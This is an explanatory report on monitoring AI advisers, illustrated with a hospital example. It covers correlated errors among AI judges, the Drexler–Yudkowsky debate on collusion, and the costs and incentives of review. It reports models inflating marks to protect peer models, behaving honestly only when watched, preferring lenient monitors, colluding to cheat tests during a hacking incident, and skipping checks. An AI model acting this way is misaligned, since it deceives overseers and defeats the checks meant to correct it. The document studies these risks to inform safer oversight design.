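Adding more judges helps less as their errors become more correlated. Averaging independent judgements cancels much of their error, but it can't cancel an error that all the judges share. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as a panel of k correlated ones:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

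Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding judges soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the average correlation. At this correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

These figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The nine judges were language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, they decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

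The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, though fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, 9.1% of their answers were wrong. On two other sets of sentences, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

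Changing the prompt barely affected the result, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. This excludes one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a plain vote on another.

Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the data on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. On a separate test with definite answers, it was equivalent to 1.99.

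A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check labels on 12,726 product descriptions (for example, whether a laptop stand is silver). The 21 combinations had an average error correlation of 0.36 and were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, similar to Kohli's panel. Yet the majority vote beat each individual combination, and an expert who audited 100 unanimous verdicts overturned none of them. With a sample of 100, the true error rate for unanimous verdicts could still be as high as about 3%.

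The two panels probably differ so much because checking a product description is easier. The answer is usually in the text, so each judge makes fewer errors, and the judges have fewer errors in common. A hospital should expect unanimous monitors to be reliable when they check whether a dose matches the patient's weight, but much less so when they judge whether a treatment plan is complete.

### Do people share fewer errors?

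Kohli reports that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the AI panels. For each pair of sentences, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the hundred that people had given, treating the annotators as interchangeable rather than tracking real panels. If Kohli used the same formula to convert these draws into effective votes, the figures imply an average correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16.

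The method may overstate how independent people are. The right answer was the majority view of the same hundred people, so a misconception that most of them shared would count as correct. Random draws also hide any tendency of particular people to err together, as two pharmacists with the same training might. The human panels also had ten votes, while the AI panel had nine. The comparison is good evidence that language models share errors that most people don't make, but it can't show how independent a hospital's pharmacists are. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still made many of the same mistakes.

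People also share some errors with AI, even when they haven't seen its answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI was wrong and one person working alone was right, a second person working alone was right only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing between the two possible answers. The cases the AI got wrong were evidently hard for people too.

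People who see the advice first can make errors that they wouldn't have made alone. This automation bias raises the correlation between a human monitor's errors and the adviser's. In the same datasets, people who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice gave up their answer about a fifth of the time. Suppose a pharmacist and an adviser are each wrong in 10% of yes-or-no cases, independently of each other. Both are then wrong in 1% of cases. If the pharmacist sees the advice first and wrong advice makes them give up a fifth of the answers they would have got right, both are wrong in 2.8% of cases.

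Hiring more pharmacists wouldn't remove this added error, because they would all be reading the same advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes how, when many people consult the same few models before making up their minds, the number of independent judges falls to roughly the number of models. A hospital with 50 pharmacists could preserve more of their independence by having each one write down the tests they would expect before opening the recommendation.

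### Another model family or a better model

Taking the monitor from a different model family may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five sets of true and false claims, mostly using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

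The benefit was small partly because about half of the joint error came from the first term of the joint-error formula, p1 × p2, which depends only on how accurate the models are. Changing model family reduced the second term by about one percentage point at best, while the joint error of individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Because the probes were more accurate than the models' written answers, they cut joint error from 13.3% to 9.1%, even though their errors were at least as correlated.

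The table below applies the formula to an adviser that is wrong in 10% of cases, using the two correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured. The monitors' error rates are invented.

| Monitor | Monitor's error rate | Correlation with adviser | Both wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Different family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |
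| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

Switching to a monitor from another model family helps if the new monitor is as good as the old one, but the benefit disappears if the new monitor's error rate is 15%. Halving the monitor's error rate helps more than switching families.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also tend to share more errors, which is an objection to choosing a more accurate monitor. In this example, though, the correlation between the monitor's errors and the advisory AI's would have to rise from 0.36 to about 0.57 before the more accurate monitor did worse than the original. Because of the upper limit, the more accurate monitor and the advisory AI also can't both be wrong in more than 5% of cases. The more accurate monitor is therefore the safer choice, although a large rise in correlation could cancel much of the gain.

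Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers shows that an independent monitor adds little if it is inaccurate. The formula gives a correlation of less than 0.1 between the testers' misses and the AI classifier's, so their misses were close to independent. But adding the testers' checks barely raised the share of dangerous commands stopped, because the testers caught so few.

Other tests of combining models from different families have given mixed results. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges failed on the same hard items. Scarinci and colleagues found a modest benefit. Three models from different families were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

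A hospital can learn more by testing candidate monitors on its own adviser. Experts could review a sample of real recommendations, collect the harmful ones, and see how many each monitor catches. Planted errors are easier to obtain but may not resemble the adviser's own. Such a test can reveal a large overlap, but it can't show that joint failures are as rare as one in a million. Butler and Finelli made this point about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low.

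### Checks without AI and different evidence

Ordinary software isn't trained on the same text as language models, so it can catch some errors that every model makes. A program that checks against a list of required tests will flag a missing kidney test even if all the models rate it unnecessary. But if the people who wrote the list relied on the same outdated guideline that the models learned from, the program will miss the same errors as the models.

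Another mechanical check, which needs no medical knowledge, is to give a model a claim and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues did this with pairs such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and two models that accept both share an error. A hospital could ask its monitor whether a patient can safely start the drug without a kidney test, and separately whether the patient needs that test first. If the monitor answers yes to both, a program could send the case to a pharmacist.

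This check misses any error that a model makes consistently. A monitor that consistently judges the test unnecessary will answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so the check will find no contradiction. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, although half of all the claims in this test were false, far more than in ordinary advice. Models trained to be consistent would contradict themselves less often, so the check would reveal even less about their errors.

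Giving each monitor different evidence can prevent shared errors that come from the evidence itself, which changing the model cannot fix. Suppose a doctor's note wrongly states that a patient's kidneys are healthy. An AI adviser, an AI monitor and a pharmacist who all read only the note will approve a drug that is unsafe for that patient. A monitor with access to the laboratory results could catch the mistake. If 2% of notes contain such an error, adding more monitors that read only the notes will not catch those cases, no matter who built the monitors.

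*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews experiments in which people took advice from several sources, and reports that the advice helped most when the sources were independent and drew on different information. People don't always notice when sources overlap. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model what they call correlation neglect, in which a person treats an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information when both rest partly on the same evidence. A doctor who has read the faulty note and then sees the adviser confirm it may feel more certain, although the note is still the only source.

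None of these studies tested whether giving AI monitors different evidence reduces joint errors, so the case for this remedy rests mainly on the arithmetic and on research with people. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, monitors without the source documents did only slightly better than guessing, so a monitor should see everything the adviser saw and at least one source that the adviser didn't, such as the laboratory's results or the pharmacy's dispensing record.

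Written criteria can also cause shared errors. Ron and colleagues traced some of the coding agents' shared failures to an ambiguous passage in the specification that all the agents received. If a hospital gives its adviser and monitor the same treatment protocol, and the protocol is unclear about when to test kidney function, both may misread it in the same way. A pharmacist could write the monitor's criteria separately at little cost, though Knight and Leveson's results suggest that the pharmacist and the people who wrote the protocol could still overlook the same thing.

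## Whether AI monitors would collude with the adviser

A colluding monitor would recognise advice as bad and pass it anyway, whereas a monitor that passes bad advice because it learned the same outdated guideline as the adviser is making an honest mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that collusion has no universal definition but generally means secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense. It is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they don't.

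### What collusion requires

Collusion requires a common aim, a way to coordinate, and a reason for each party to keep to the arrangement. If the hospital's adviser favoured one company's drugs, the monitor would have to share that aim or have another that the adviser could advance. It would have to identify which recommendations to let through, either from a signal in the wording or by working out what the adviser was doing. Letting them through would also have to serve the monitor's aims better than flagging them.

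A hospital can partly separate collusion from shared ignorance. If the monitor passes a recommendation that omits a kidney test, staff can ask it separately whether that patient needs one. If it answers yes, it had the knowledge but may have overlooked the omission. Staff can then present the same recommendation as a pharmacist's work. If the monitor flags the omission only then, it is favouring the adviser, although this doesn't prove that the two are coordinating. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, call this the fundamental difficulty in monitoring AI systems for collusion, because models with similar training can behave alike without any coordination.

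### Drexler's argument

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people can build groups of AI systems in which collusion would fail, even if no member of the group is trustworthy. It lists conditions that make collusion harder, and Drexler's 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds restricted communication to the list. The hospital examples below are not Drexler's.

| Condition | Why it hinders collusion | In a hospital |
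|---|---|---|
| Many systems | More parties have to agree | Several monitors check each recommendation |
| One defector is enough | A single honest report ruins the scheme | Any monitor's flag holds the prescription |
| Different histories, knowledge and roles | The systems are less likely to share an aim | The monitor comes from another developer, which trained it to find faults |
| Restricted communication | The systems can't agree on a plan | The monitor can't exchange messages with the adviser |
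| Single decisions that others can't observe | Nobody can reward or punish a partner later | Each check starts with no memory of earlier ones |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | No system can be sure what the others will do | The hospital doesn't tell the monitor which model wrote the advice |

The first two conditions depend on each other. If each of ten monitors had a 90% chance of going along with a scheme, and they decided independently, all ten would go along only 35% of the time. If they were identical copies that always decided alike, the chance would still be 90%. But if any single flag could hold a prescription, ten independent monitors with a false-alarm rate of 5% each would hold up about 40% of sound prescriptions.

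Game theory explains why memory matters. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, model two sellers who could both profit by keeping prices high. In each round a seller earns C if both keep to the arrangement, N if both compete, and D if it undercuts a partner who keeps to the arrangement, where D is more than C and C is more than N. If undercutting ends the arrangement for good, a seller does best to keep to it only when

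δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N),

where δ is the weight it gives to the next round's profit compared with this one's. If D is 15, C is 10 and N is 5, δ has to be at least 0.5. A system that treats each decision as the only one has a δ of 0 and will always undercut. A monitor without memory is in a similar position, provided that flagging bad advice earns it more than passing it does.

Drexler applies the argument to question-answering systems partly because they fit these conditions well. A developer can give a fixed model one question at a time, control what information it receives, and have other systems criticise the answer before anyone acts on it. He expects developers to want most of this anyway, because competing proposals and varied critics improve the answers. His broader aim is to answer a common objection to using very capable AI to help with AI safety, namely that the systems would collude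 to defeat any checks on each other.

A developer can also remove part of the adviser's motive to collude through training. Drexler points out that advice optimised to produce a result is also optimised to win acceptance, since advice that nobody follows produces nothing. An adviser trained this way would benefit from a lenient monitor. If the developer instead scores advice on what would happen if someone followed it, the adviser gains nothing by getting past the monitor. But Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems whose messages appeal to users.

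### Objections and replies

When Drexler restated the argument online in 2022, Yudkowsky objected that if twenty systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, they would probably find a way to do so, perhaps one that no human had thought of. For example, each could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. Systems that could do this would not need to exchange messages or have a shared past, so the objection is to the premises about communication and memory.

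Drexler replied that nobody had spelled out the assumptions behind such predictions, a point he took from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He also argues that systems this perceptive would realise that some of the others, including judges and competitors, were unlike them, and would conclude that collusion was too risky. This argument holds only if at least one judge would report the scheme. If all the judges would prefer to be free of human control, their other differences may not matter.

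Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky accepted that developers might be able to stop these from colluding, but asked how that would protect anyone from the stronger systems that would follow within months. Drexler proposed using the weaker systems to plan and build defences before the stronger ones arrived. A hospital choosing a monitor today faces an easier problem, because it only has to stop weaker systems from colluding.

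Another critic attacked the premise about diversity, arguing that copies of one model may have no reason to betray one another, because each can expect the others to decide exactly as it does. The critic also doubted that anyone could restrict communication between models on the internet, or keep models trained on much the same text from sharing knowledge. Drexler agreed that people should often treat copies as a single source, and said that AI critics and auditors should not be copies of the system they check. He added that some restrictions work even on copies, which can't coordinate around new information if they have no channel to share it. He claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail don't refute him. The critic replied that people choosing a safety method need to know what is likely as well as what is possible, and Drexler accepted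 this.

Some developers try to make the monitor treat the adviser as unrelated to itself. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), the monitor's instructions describe the assistant it watches as "qualitatively different from you", with different training data and a different architecture. This description is easy to add, but a capable model may not treat it as true, especially if it is false.

One objection to the premise that collusion gets harder as numbers grow comes from politics. Authoritarian rulers often keep their inner circle small because a rebel in a larger group can more easily gather enough support for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people. Both points can be true, because a coup needs only enough supporters, whereas a scheme to pass bad advice needs every monitor if any one of them can stop it by flagging the advice. A hospital that decided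 by majority vote would be closer to the ruler's position, because the scheme would need only a majority of the monitors.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares renewed the sceptical case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page in its online material, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, compares the plan to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children, who can reward informers from a chest of treasure only until the sociopaths are able to take it. This analogy challenges the premise that opposed roles give a monitor a lasting reason to report. The page also argues that the critics Drexler relies on may be either too weak to see through the adviser's tricks or capable enough to betray people themselves. It disputes the premise about communication by pointing out that separately trained models can already send each other secret messages.

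Its most serious argument that a monitor with unwanted aims might collude concerns the stakes. If AI systems helped people build a superintelligence that served humanity, any system that wanted something else would lose its last chance to get it. Leaving aside any penalty for failure, such a monitor would gain by siding with the adviser even at a 1% chance of success, if success were worth more than 100 times the reward for reporting. The argument is strongest for advice about AI development, since a hospital's monitor would gain nothing comparable by ignoring a missing blood test.

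### What models have done

Experiments with AI systems that set prices test several of Drexler's premises directly, although the systems are competing sellers and not monitors. Keppo and colleagues had language models set prices repeatedly, without telling them to collude, and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level:

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---:|
| Two patient models | 22% |
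| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Differences in aims, information and type of program weakened collusion, as Drexler would expect. Adding sellers weakened it only once there were four. A difference in size did not weaken it, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. A hospital that uses a smaller version of its adviser to check the advice may therefore get little protection from the difference in size.

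In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams of models that were supposed to cooperate on tasks such as transferring patients between hospitals. They gave two members of each team a private channel but no instruction to misuse it. With 11 of the 19 models tested, the channel improved the pair's results relative to its teammates'. This is weak evidence, since about half the models would show some gain by chance if the channel had no effect. When the researchers told the pair to put its own interests first, the pair gained with 15 of the 19 models. Models often planned to collude but didn't do it, so a hospital that read only the messages between its systems could mistake a plan to collude for actual collusion. Auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion.

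The evidence closest to monitoring comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which tested eight models in scenarios where doing the assigned task properly would lead to another model's shutdown. All eight acted to protect the other model without being asked. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that some models inflated a weak model's marks to keep it in service, and some marked honestly only when they believed people were watching. The models were more protective of those with a record of cooperation, but they also protected uncooperative ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and refused the task, which is much safer in a monitor because people can see it.

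The researchers don't know why the models did this. The models may have been playing a role, copying patterns from their training data or applying lessons about avoiding harm too broadly. The scenarios made the threat of shutdown clear, whereas a hospital monitor's flag normally holds up one prescription. Still, a hospital would be wise not to tell its monitor that repeated flags could get the adviser replaced.

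An adviser might also seek a lenient monitor. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that most models that could choose their own monitor strongly preferred an AI to a human, and gave efficiency as the reason. When the choice included junior, senior and lead human reviewers, the models switched between the AI and the junior reviewer and rarely picked the stricter ones. They seem to have wanted a lenient monitor, whether AI or human. The adviser should therefore have no say in who monitors it.

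The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shows that having many agents does not by itself prevent them from cooperating. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help them all to cheat on their tests, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some even risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. One agent declined because it judged the activity malicious, according to a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. A single refusal can stop an attack only if someone who can act learns of it, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week afterwards.

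Both sides of the argument can cite this case as evidence. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, and they had a common aim and days to communicate over a shared channel, so Drexler's premises predict that they would cooperate. But the case also supports the critic who doubted that restrictions on communication would hold, because OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. None of the agents was assigned to monitor the others, so the case doesn't show how a monitor would have behaved.

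### Bribery, pressure and persuasion

Human monitors can also side against the people they serve. A drug company might bribe a pharmacist, a manager might pressure staff to stop delaying prescriptions, or the adviser's arguments might persuade a pharmacist. Bribery has the same three requirements as collusion between AI systems. Money provides the common aim, the pharmacist has to know which recommendations to pass, and both sides stay quiet because exposure would ruin them. Pressure and persuasion require less, since a pharmacist can give in without making a deal.

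Idowu and colleagues describe "cognitive capture", in which regulators who deal with an industry for years adopt its outlook without noticing. Agencies rotate staff to counter this. Capture can happen faster in AI monitors, as it did when METR's AI analysts took on the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. An organisation can also rotate AI monitors by switching between models.

Competition authorities break up cartels by rewarding the first member to confess. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest rewarding AI systems that report collusion in a similar way, but they note that a system might file false reports to collect the reward, and that the threat of punishment means little when a developer can very easily copy, alter or restart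 the system.

In the hospital group with 50 pharmacists, one corrupt pharmacist sees only about two of the day's 100 harmful recommendations. To control every check, a briber would have to approach all 50, and if each had a 5% chance of reporting the offer, the chance that nobody reported it would be about 8%. If 50 copies of one AI monitor did the same work, wording that persuaded one copy would probably persuade most of the others. Anyone with access to the same model could also test wordings privately, with no risk that a copy would report the attempt.

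Having many monitors gives much less protection against pressure and persuasion. One instruction from management reaches all 50 pharmacists, much as a change to the written criteria reaches every copy of an AI monitor. The adviser's arguments also reach all 50 pharmacists.

Once the hospital discovers the problem, it can replace every copy of an AI monitor in one step, whereas it would have to investigate its pharmacists one at a time. But it would have to recheck everything the compromised monitor had handled, which after 30 days would be 6,000 recommendations for one pharmacist and 300,000 for the AI monitor.

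## What monitoring costs

Reviewers' time is only part of the cost of checking a hospital's adviser. Someone has to resolve every flag, including the false ones, and a patient may wait for treatment in the meantime. Staff also have to write criteria, train reviewers and test the monitor on cases with known answers. Harmful recommendations that the monitor misses also cause losses, which can exceed all the other costs combined.

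Set-up costs more per recommendation for small organisations. If set-up cost $50,000 a year, the hospital group would pay about 1.4 cents for each of its 10,000 daily recommendations, while a clinic with 20 a day would pay almost $7 each.

### When a review pays for itself

Checking pays when the average loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

b × h × L > c + (1 − b) × f × a.

Here b is the base rate, h is the hit rate, and L is the loss avoided by catching one error, minus the cost of confirming and correcting it. The cost of reviewing one recommendation is c, the false-alarm rate is f, and the cost of one false alarm, including any delay to treatment, is a.

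Suppose that pharmacists catch half of the harmful recommendations and raise no false alarms, and that each review costs $2. At the hospital group's base rate of 1%, review pays for itself if a harmful recommendation would cost more than $400. If a more accurate adviser cut that rate to 0.1%, the threshold would rise to $4,000.

The rule applies to one recommendation at a time, so it leaves out volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate while the number of applications triples, and so makes 50% more harmful approvals.

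The rule also treats the length of a review as fixed, although reviewers can choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses search theory to work out the error rate below which checking isn't worth any time at all:

threshold = time to find an error ÷ (time the error costs later − time to fix it now).

If checking a recommendation takes five minutes on average, fixing an error takes ten, and missing one wastes ten hours, the threshold is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The hospital group's 1% is barely above that. To be 95% confident that an adviser's error rate was below the threshold, a hospital would have to check 352 recommendations and find no errors.

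In this model, a reviewer who checks for exactly as long as it is worthwhile lets errors through at the threshold rate, however bad the adviser is. A better adviser saves the reviewer time, but no fewer errors get through until it is good enough to go unchecked. This result holds only if the chance of finding an error rises with checking time in a particular way, and Lijo reports that it fails under other assumptions.

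### The hospital group's bill

This example assumes that a pharmacist costs $60 an hour, reading a recommendation or checking a flag takes two minutes, and an AI monitor costs $0.02 per recommendation. Pharmacists who read everything catch half of the harmful recommendations. With an AI monitor, pharmacists check only the flags and decide each one correctly.

| Arrangement | Cost per day | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Cost per catch |
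|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pharmacists read everything | $20,000 | 50 | 50 | $400 |
| AI monitor with a 90% hit rate | $1,370 | 90 | 10 | $15 |
| AI monitor with a 30% hit rate | $1,250 | 30 | 70 | $42 |

The second row shows the monitor from earlier examples, which raises 585 flags a day. The AI's reading costs $200 and the pharmacists' checks cost $1,170. In the third row, the monitor shares most of the adviser's errors, so it catches far fewer of them but still raises 495 false alarms.

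A monitor can have a low cost per catch and still miss more harmful recommendations than pharmacists would. With the third monitor, each catch costs about a tenth of what it costs with pharmacists alone, but 70 harmful recommendations get through each day, compared with 50 when pharmacists read everything. Its daily bill is $120 lower than the better monitor's because there are fewer true flags to check.

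A monitor's average cost per catch shows how large the loss from an error must be before the monitor is better than none. To choose between two monitors, a hospital needs to know the extra cost of each extra catch. The pharmacists cost $18,750 more than the third monitor and catch 20 more harmful recommendations, which is about $940 per extra catch. If a harmful recommendation costs more than that on average, the pharmacists are the better choice. Health economists compare treatments in the same way, and Lijo proposes using the same method for work done with AI.

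Even this comparison counts every catch equally, although a monitor that finds 30 potentially fatal omissions may be worth more than one that finds 50 minor ones.

The better AI monitor's cost per catch could also easily exceed $15. If pharmacists wrongly dismissed half of its true flags, each catch would cost about $30. If every false alarm also delayed treatment at a cost of $50, the 495 false alarms would add $24,750 a day, and the arrangement would cost more than having pharmacists read everything.

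### Current prices and review times

Two minutes is optimistic for anything longer than a simple prescription. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, cites a US state where experienced caseworkers took just under five minutes to check income alone in a food-benefit case. A broader check took about 7.5 minutes. At 7.5 minutes per check, the pharmacists' bill would be $75,000 a day and each catch would cost $1,500.

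Complex work takes far longer to review. Lijo cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, where experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to grade someone else's attempt. At $60 an hour, a 109-minute review costs $109.

AI developers charge by the token, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. The table uses late-2026 rates from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and OpenAI's general rate table. In the short check, the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 400. With the long record, it reads 50,000 and writes 2,000.

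| Model | Rate per million tokens (read / written) | Short check | Long record |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0005 | $0.006 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.01 | $0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.02 | $0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.04 | $0.48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.05 | $0.60 |

The assumed $0.02 therefore buys a short check by Claude Opus 5.5. Having Opus read a long record for every recommendation would cost $2,400 a day, about twice as much as the pharmacists' time on flags. Claude Haiku 5.5 can read the long record for less than a third of the price of Opus's short check. Kumar and colleagues found that source documents helped monitors much more than an expensive model did, so a hospital on a tight budget should probably pay for more reading before a more expensive model, provided that the cheap model stays reliable on long records.

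Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait, which would suit an overnight audit but not checks made while a patient is in the room. Open-ended investigations cost far more than routine checks, and METR's involved $400,000 of model use.

Using a better adviser is sometimes cheaper than adding a monitor to a weaker one. In one of Lijo's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 20 short financial briefs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked them. This cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. Neither arrangement let an error through.

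Chohlas-Wood's study compares the cost of human review with and without AI flags, using real records of errors in food-benefit payments. Reviewers who had only a statistical risk score for each case cost about seven times as much as those who also had AI flags. But this was a simulation in which no AI read any case files. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of the flags would be right, that checking one would take five minutes, and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors they checked, which comes to about eight minutes per corrected error. With the hospital monitor's precision of 15%, it would be about 40 minutes, and much of the advantage could disappear. The simulated AI also couldn't detect income that an applicant had never reported, much as a monitor can't find a missing test if nothing in the record suggests it.

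### Paying people to keep checking

Paying a pharmacist for their time doesn't guarantee their attention. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in a 2025 paper, *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, that firms must pay more for attention as AI improves. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may then rationally delay adopting AI, let it run unchecked, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

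Yin, Su and Li (2026) restate the result and prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, an employer can't see how carefully a reviewer checks, so it bases pay on whether the final output is correct. Pay can't be negative. The reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong and weighs the expected pay against the effort of checking.

Suppose a pharmacist earns a reward for every recommendation that is correct when it leaves their desk. Checking makes a difference only if the adviser was wrong and the pharmacist notices, which happens with probability b × h. If a check takes $2 worth of effort, it is worth the pharmacist's while only when

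reward ≥ $2 ÷ (b × h).

With a base rate of 1% and a hit rate of 50%, the reward has to be $400. Because 99.5% of recommendations would earn it, the hospital would pay about $4 million a day for $20,000 worth of effort. If the adviser's error rate fell to 0.1%, the hospital would pay about $40 million a day.

No hospital would pay people this way, and the very large figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct output, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/b. For more elaborate rules based on final accuracy, the minimum they prove grows only with the logarithm of 1/b. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% raises that minimum by half rather than tenfold.

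A hospital can also see more than the employer in the model, because its records show both what the adviser recommended and what the pharmacist changed. Paying pharmacists $400 for each confirmed catch would give them the same incentive to check, and would cost about $20,000 a day. If the adviser then became ten times as accurate, the reward would have to rise to $4,000, and the hospital would spend the same amount each day for five catches instead of 50. Part of the paradox therefore survives, because each catch costs more as errors become rarer. Large rewards would also tempt pharmacists to dispute sound advice.

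Pharmacists have other reasons to check, such as their licence and their concern for patients. These reduce what a hospital has to pay, but they may weaken in the same way, because checking protects very few patients when it almost never finds an error.

Experiments give stronger evidence that AI predictions can reduce people's effort than that pay improves their accuracy. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters without AI help were right 68.9% of the time with a bonus and 67.3% without one, but the difference was not significant. A bonus didn't improve accuracy with AI help either. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes much over-reliance on AI to badly designed incentives, but its more targeted bonuses could also make people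 rely less on the AI when it was clearly better.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a random share of cases and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. The incentive then depends on how many errors the employer plants, so it doesn't weaken as the AI improves. If the hospital planted errors in 2% of the AI's recommendations, a $200 bonus would justify $2 of effort, and the bonuses would come to about $20,000 a day. The paper's experiments relied on assumptions about how reviewers would respond to such bonuses, so they don't show what real pharmacists would do. If a pharmacist missed a planted error, the hospital would also need a reliable way to withdraw it before it reached a patient.

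In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon suggests making inspection faster or easier. Under the formula above, halving the effort of a check halves the reward required for it.

An AI monitor doesn't need a bonus, but it may also skip checks if its instructions say how much time they take. Lijo told Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as a reviewer, that looking up a figure took three minutes and that missing an error would waste ten hours. Each brief contained nine figures, and 30% of the briefs had an error. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained an error. Warning it that the 3% rate was unverified didn't help. A hospital can avoid this problem for free by leaving the adviser's track record out of the monitor's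 instructions.

### The human labels that AI monitors need

An AI monitor's verdicts are cheap, but a hospital needs trusted verdicts, usually from experts, to find out how often the monitor is wrong. Suppose the hospital wants to know what share of its adviser's 10,000 recommendations are sound. It can have the monitor judge all of them and ask experts to judge a random 1,000. If the monitor passes 3 percentage points more of that sample than the experts do, the hospital can subtract 3 points from the monitor's overall pass rate, a correction statisticians call debiasing.

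Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much expert work this can save. If r is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the true ones, each expert label is worth at most

1 ÷ (1 − r²)

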